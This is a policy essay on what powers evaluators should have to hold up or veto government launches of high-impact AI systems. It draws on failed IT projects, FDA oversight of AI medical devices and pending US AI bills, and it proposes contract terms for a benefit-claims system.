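Evaluators should be able to hold up a high-impact AI system until they have finished testing it, but an accountable official should usually make the final decision. If the system fails a test that the agency set in advance, that official should come from outside the project and should have to justify in writing any decision to proceed. Giving evaluators a veto would not necessarily be safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep medical devices off the market, but it has still allowed many AI products through on limited evidence.

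### Six powers, from advice to a veto

The powers an evaluator might have are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. People can get around any of them, including a veto.

| Power | Who can override it | How a project office can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Anyone who receives it | Leave it out of the briefing, or find another adviser |
| A report sent directly to the deciding official | The deciding official | Reassure the official that the problems are in hand |
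| Publication, or a report to the legislature | The deciding official, at some political cost | Restrict the report, or launch before it is due |
| A duty to answer in writing | The official who writes the answer | Answer in general terms, or after the launch |
| A hold point until tests are complete | Whoever can grant a waiver | Shrink the tests, or call the launch a pilot |
| A veto | The legislature, a court, or whoever appoints and funds the evaluator | Define the product so that the veto does not cover it |

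Sending the report directly to the deciding official stops the project office from withholding it, as the Phoenix executives did with Gartner's warning. But this does little if the official already knows about the problems. About a year before HealthCare.gov opened, the head of CMS had her technical advisor's reports.

Publishing the findings lets outsiders embarrass the official, but it can work slowly. New York's chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after journalists published its mistakes.

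Requiring an official to answer findings in writing makes them either fix a problem or accept it under their own name, but somebody else has to judge the answer. Cover Oregon's managers answered most of Maximus's findings and carried on, though their answers were often too poor for Maximus to close the findings. An evaluator should be able to reject an answer and take the disagreement to a more senior official. The internal reviewers of high-impact AI in US agencies have no right to do this.

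Under a hold point, the system can't launch until the evaluator finishes the tests, but it doesn't have to pass them. CMS never completed an end-to-end test of HealthCare.gov, so a hold point would have forced it either to run one or to sign a waiver. The easiest way to evade a hold point is to cut the list of tests, as the Phoenix executives did, so the evaluator should decide what counts as complete. If a launch can go ahead after 60 days without a result, the vendor gains by answering the evaluator's questions late, so any time limit should pause while the evaluator is waiting for access or information from the vendor.

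If the evaluator has a veto, nobody in the agency can launch the system over its objection. However, an administration that dislikes the evaluator's decisions can replace it or cut its staff. The Pentagon's test office lost at least half its civilian posts in 2025 even though it cannot block a weapon. A veto would have given its critics more reason to weaken it.

### The case for a veto

Officials under schedule pressure discount warnings because a delay is visible immediately and they get the blame for it, whereas the harm from a bad launch comes later and falls mostly on other people. The managers of HealthCare.gov and Phoenix had good warnings and launched anyway.

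A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *L* the harm if it launches with that fault, *d* the chance that more testing would catch the fault, and *D* the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *D*

Suppose a month's delay costs $1 million, a faulty launch would do $20 million of harm, and a month of testing would catch 80 percent of serious faults. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above 6.25 percent. An official who counts only a tenth of the harm, because it falls on claimants, will wait only if the chance is above 62.5 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, this official will launch when the agency should wait.

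More warnings may not correct such a bias. In Oregon, officials came to see red ratings as normal. They could not have treated a veto that way, because the exchange could not have opened until the evaluator agreed. A vendor also has more reason to fix its product before submitting it if it expects that the evaluator could reject it.

### The case against

Evaluators have the opposite bias. They get blamed for approving a system that fails, but not for the benefits people miss while a good system waits. In the same example, an evaluator who gives those lost benefits a tenth of their true weight will insist on waiting if the chance of a fault is above 0.6 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent, the agency should launch, but the evaluator will stop it.

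The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, shows how a legislature can build in this caution. It would license private organisations to check the largest AI developers. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. None of the bill's listed grounds for losing a licence covers needless alarms, so a sensible verifier would recommend corrections freely. This may be the right policy for catastrophic risks, where *L* is enormous, but it would be a poor one for low-stakes software, such as a system that sorts fishing permit applications.

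A veto is also less useful if the tests are bad. If a month of testing would catch only 10 percent of serious faults, the threshold in the example rises from 6.25 to 50 percent. Inadequate testing is a current problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and a gate in government procurement, rely on evaluation methods and other groundwork that do not yet exist. Tests for benefit claims are better because experts can work out the right answers beforehand.

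The most serious objection is that letting evaluators stop a purchase would make officials less accountable. Whether to launch depends partly on things the evaluator may know little about, such as how badly the old system is failing or what else the agency could do with the money. Legislators can question and dismiss the official who makes this decision. If an evaluator makes it, the official can blame the evaluator for the delay or, after a bad launch, point out that the evaluator approved. But this argument holds only if records show who decided. Nobody recorded the decision to launch Phoenix, so leaving it with officials did not make any of them clearly accountable.

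A veto also gives the project office more reason to find a lenient evaluator. S.i. Systems would have approved Phoenix with or without one.

These arguments favour a middle course. The agency sets pass marks before testing, the evaluator decides when the tests are complete, and a system that misses a mark can't launch unless a senior official outside the project overrides the result in writing. The official can still approve the launch, but can't do so by ignoring a report. An official who has to sign for the expected harm will probably also give it a little more weight.

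### What FDA's veto has done for AI medical devices

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a medical device, and because it is not the customer, it does not need the product delivered. Companies have three main routes to market. Under 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices.

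FDA's veto has not stopped AI devices from reaching the market. Its list had 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 that had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and only 21 through premarket approval.

The delay is moderate if FDA meets its review goals. Its agreement with device makers for 2023 to 2027 sets a goal of deciding 95 percent of 510(k) applications within 90 days. The goal for premarket approval is 180 days, or 320 if an outside panel advises on the device. These goals exclude the time the company takes to collect evidence and answer FDA's questions.

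FDA's list cannot show how often the agency refuses an AI device, because it contains only authorised ones. Even a full count of refusals would miss companies that withdrew an application, or never filed one because they expected a refusal. For example, none of the listed devices uses generative AI. FDA may be blocking such products, or companies may not be applying. Companies may also be selling products that FDA does not review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only some health AI as medical devices, and health care also uses AI for financial and administrative work.

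Some authorised devices turn out to have faults. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8 percent) had been recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years of FDA's decision. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched a slightly later list with FDA's recall database and found a higher rate. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports those results as 60 of 950 devices recalled, with 182 recall events. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors.

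A recall rate of 5 or 6 percent is hard to judge. It leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and Michigan's experience shows that a system can be wrong for years before anyone measures its errors. It also overstates the number of products that could not be fixed, because a recall can mean a software correction. Ren and Caiani (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had formally withdrawn few of the devices.

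The recalled devices were less likely to have a reported clinical performance study. Of the 43 in the *Generalizability* study, 13 (30 percent) had one, compared with about 56 percent of all 903 devices, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Companies therefore recalled about 2.6 percent of the devices with a reported study and 7.5 percent of the rest. This doesn't prove that studies prevent recalls, since companies that run them may also build better products. But Ren and Caiani also found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. They estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had about three times the risk of recall, although the range of uncertainty included no difference.

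The FDA can refuse to clear a device, but its 510(k) route doesn't require companies to test the device prospectively on people. A device can therefore be cleared before anyone has tried it in ordinary use. An agency would have the same weakness if it gave its evaluator a veto but let the evaluator rely on the vendor's documents. If the agency had to choose between a veto and an operational test with its own staff and claims, it would do better to require the test.

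### The bills before Congress

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would let the US government block dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who checks the model | What could stop it | Whom it binds |
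|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A government block, but no binding federal safety standards | Developers |
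| SAFE AI Act (Senate, July 2026) | Not an evaluation scheme | A ban on using certain models | Federal agencies |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to the FDA's model, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but the administration's cyber tests are formally voluntary, so a legal duty would still be a large change.

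The House SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the best access, letting them test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. The bill would also include civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill is only a discussion draft, and in November Beyer said he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, and agencies would sign many contracts in that time.

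The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* described an earlier version, in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a private verifier found too dangerous to release. This would protect developers from one overcautious evaluator, but a vendor might be able to sell the model for a long time before the court ruled. The piece favoured private verifiers over a larger government centre because the necessary tests have not been invented yet. That supports letting several groups try different methods, but it gives little reason to trust any single group's results.

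None of these three bills would govern an agency's purchase directly. They would keep an agency from buying a model that the government had blocked, but an approved model could still be wrong for the job. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a fraud detector trained on an agency's past claims would use a tiny fraction of that. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Tens of thousands of false fraud findings, like those in Michigan, would not normally qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

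The Senate's SAFE AI Act is meant to prohibit the use of certain AI models across the federal government, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026). The Act's full name suggests that it targets fake exploitative material, so it would probably not help with a model that miscalculates benefits. A list of banned models also can't reflect how an agency has set up a permitted one.

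If Congress wants to govern purchases, it could put M-25-21's testing requirements into law and add a hold point and a written override. Then an administration could not remove them by issuing a new memorandum.

### Who would do the checking

Evaluators with the legal power to stop a purchase also need time to use it. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking AI's work. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents run without a person checking them only with minimal privileges and good risk management, and he wanted vendors to do more.

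Rojas was talking about supervising systems in use, but agencies need the same kind of people to test systems beforehand. His solution makes this testing more important, since nobody may be watching when the system makes its first serious mistake. Other agencies at the conference were more optimistic, and one Customs and Border Protection official favoured keeping people involved. Even so, the Library of Congress said its programme for AI experiments often got more proposals than it could support.

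As a rough estimate, a hold point would require about nine people working full time at an agency with 20 high-impact systems. This assumes that the agency tests each system three times a year because of updates and changes in the rules, and that each test involves judging about 3,000 answers, which takes 250 hours. The total is 15,000 hours a year, excluding the time needed to design the tests, examine logs and write reports. Nine people is a small team for a department with tens of thousands of employees, but a small agency would struggle to find them.

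If an agency imposes a hold point without hiring anyone, systems will queue up. The Chief AI Officer will come under pressure to grant waivers, or the evaluators will approve systems they have barely looked at. It would be better to apply the hold point to fewer systems and test those properly. Agencies that do similar work could also share an evaluation team, as NASA's projects do, though the experts who know how a benefit claim should be decided would still have to come from the benefits agency.

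### Contract terms for a system that decides benefit claims

An agency can write most of these powers into a contract without waiting for Congress. For example, it might want a hosted system to decide benefit claims in a programme where 10,000 eligible people apply each month, from a vendor that rents the underlying model from another company. The numbers here are examples that an agency should adjust to its own programme.

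1. Access: the evaluator gets an account identical to the ones staff will use, complete logs and a description of the training data. The vendor also names an engineer who must answer questions within two working days.
2. Frozen version: the vendor records the exact model, instructions, settings and reference documents under test. It may not change any of them without 60 days' notice and access to both versions. If it can't keep the old version running that long, the agency may suspend the system and stop paying.
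3. Test thresholds: out of 3,000 randomly chosen claims that experts agree the agency should pay, the system may refuse no more than 20. For each of four groups with unusual claims, such as seasonal workers, it may refuse no more than six out of another 600.
4. Hold point: the system may not decide a real claim until the evaluator certifies that the tests are complete and the deciding official has the results. Until then, the vendor receives no more than a tenth of the first year's price. A pilot counts as real use if it can affect anyone's payment.
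5. Reporting line: the evaluator sends the same report on the same day to the deciding official, the agency's inspector general, the project office and the vendor. The vendor may attach a reply but not edit the report. The agency publishes a version without trade secrets or test questions.
6. Override in writing: if the system misses a threshold, only the head of the agency may allow it into use. The decision must list each missed threshold, estimate how many people the errors will affect, and go to the inspector general and the legislature before launch. It expires after 90 days.
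7. Retest triggers: the evaluator repeats every test once a year and after any change to the model or the benefit rules. A change to the instructions or reference documents, or a sudden rise in successful appeals, triggers a shorter test of 600 claims.
8. Exit: the agency may stop using the system at any time without a penalty. Within 30 days the vendor hands over all claim records and logs in a format that other software can read. Officials reopen every refusal by a version that later fails a test.

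Meeting the main threshold would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 100 eligible claims. The limit for each group is looser, at 2 in 100, because the samples are smaller. A system that wrongly refused 0.5 percent of eligible claims in every group would pass all five tests about 80 percent of the time, and the vendor could raise those odds only by improving the system. Judging 5,400 answers at five minutes each would take four experts about three weeks.

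These thresholds cover only wrongful refusals, so a system could meet them by paying everyone. The agency would need a separate limit on payments to ineligible people. It could make that limit looser, because wrongful refusals usually do more harm.

The override is meant to be uncomfortable for the head of the agency. If the system refused 45 of the 3,000 claims, or 1.5 percent, the head would have to write that it would refuse payment to about 150 eligible people a month. Overriding could still be the right decision if the existing staff refused 300. The agency should therefore measure its staff's errors on the same claims before it buys the system.

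A contract cannot fully bind the agency's own officials, because the agency and the vendor can agree to change it. The head of the agency should therefore also issue the hold point, reporting line and override as internal rules, and the contract should require the head's signature on any amendment to its terms on these three points.

Some vendors will refuse to give the 60 days' notice because they don't control the underlying model. The agency could then choose a product whose model it can run itself, or accept shorter notice and keep a set of tests ready.

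The exit term will probably cost the most, because the agency has to keep the old process working, with enough trained staff to run it, for at least the first year. A project office looking for savings will want to cut those jobs early, as Canada did with its pay advisors. If it cuts them, the agency will still have the right to suspend the system but no other way to decide the next month's claims.
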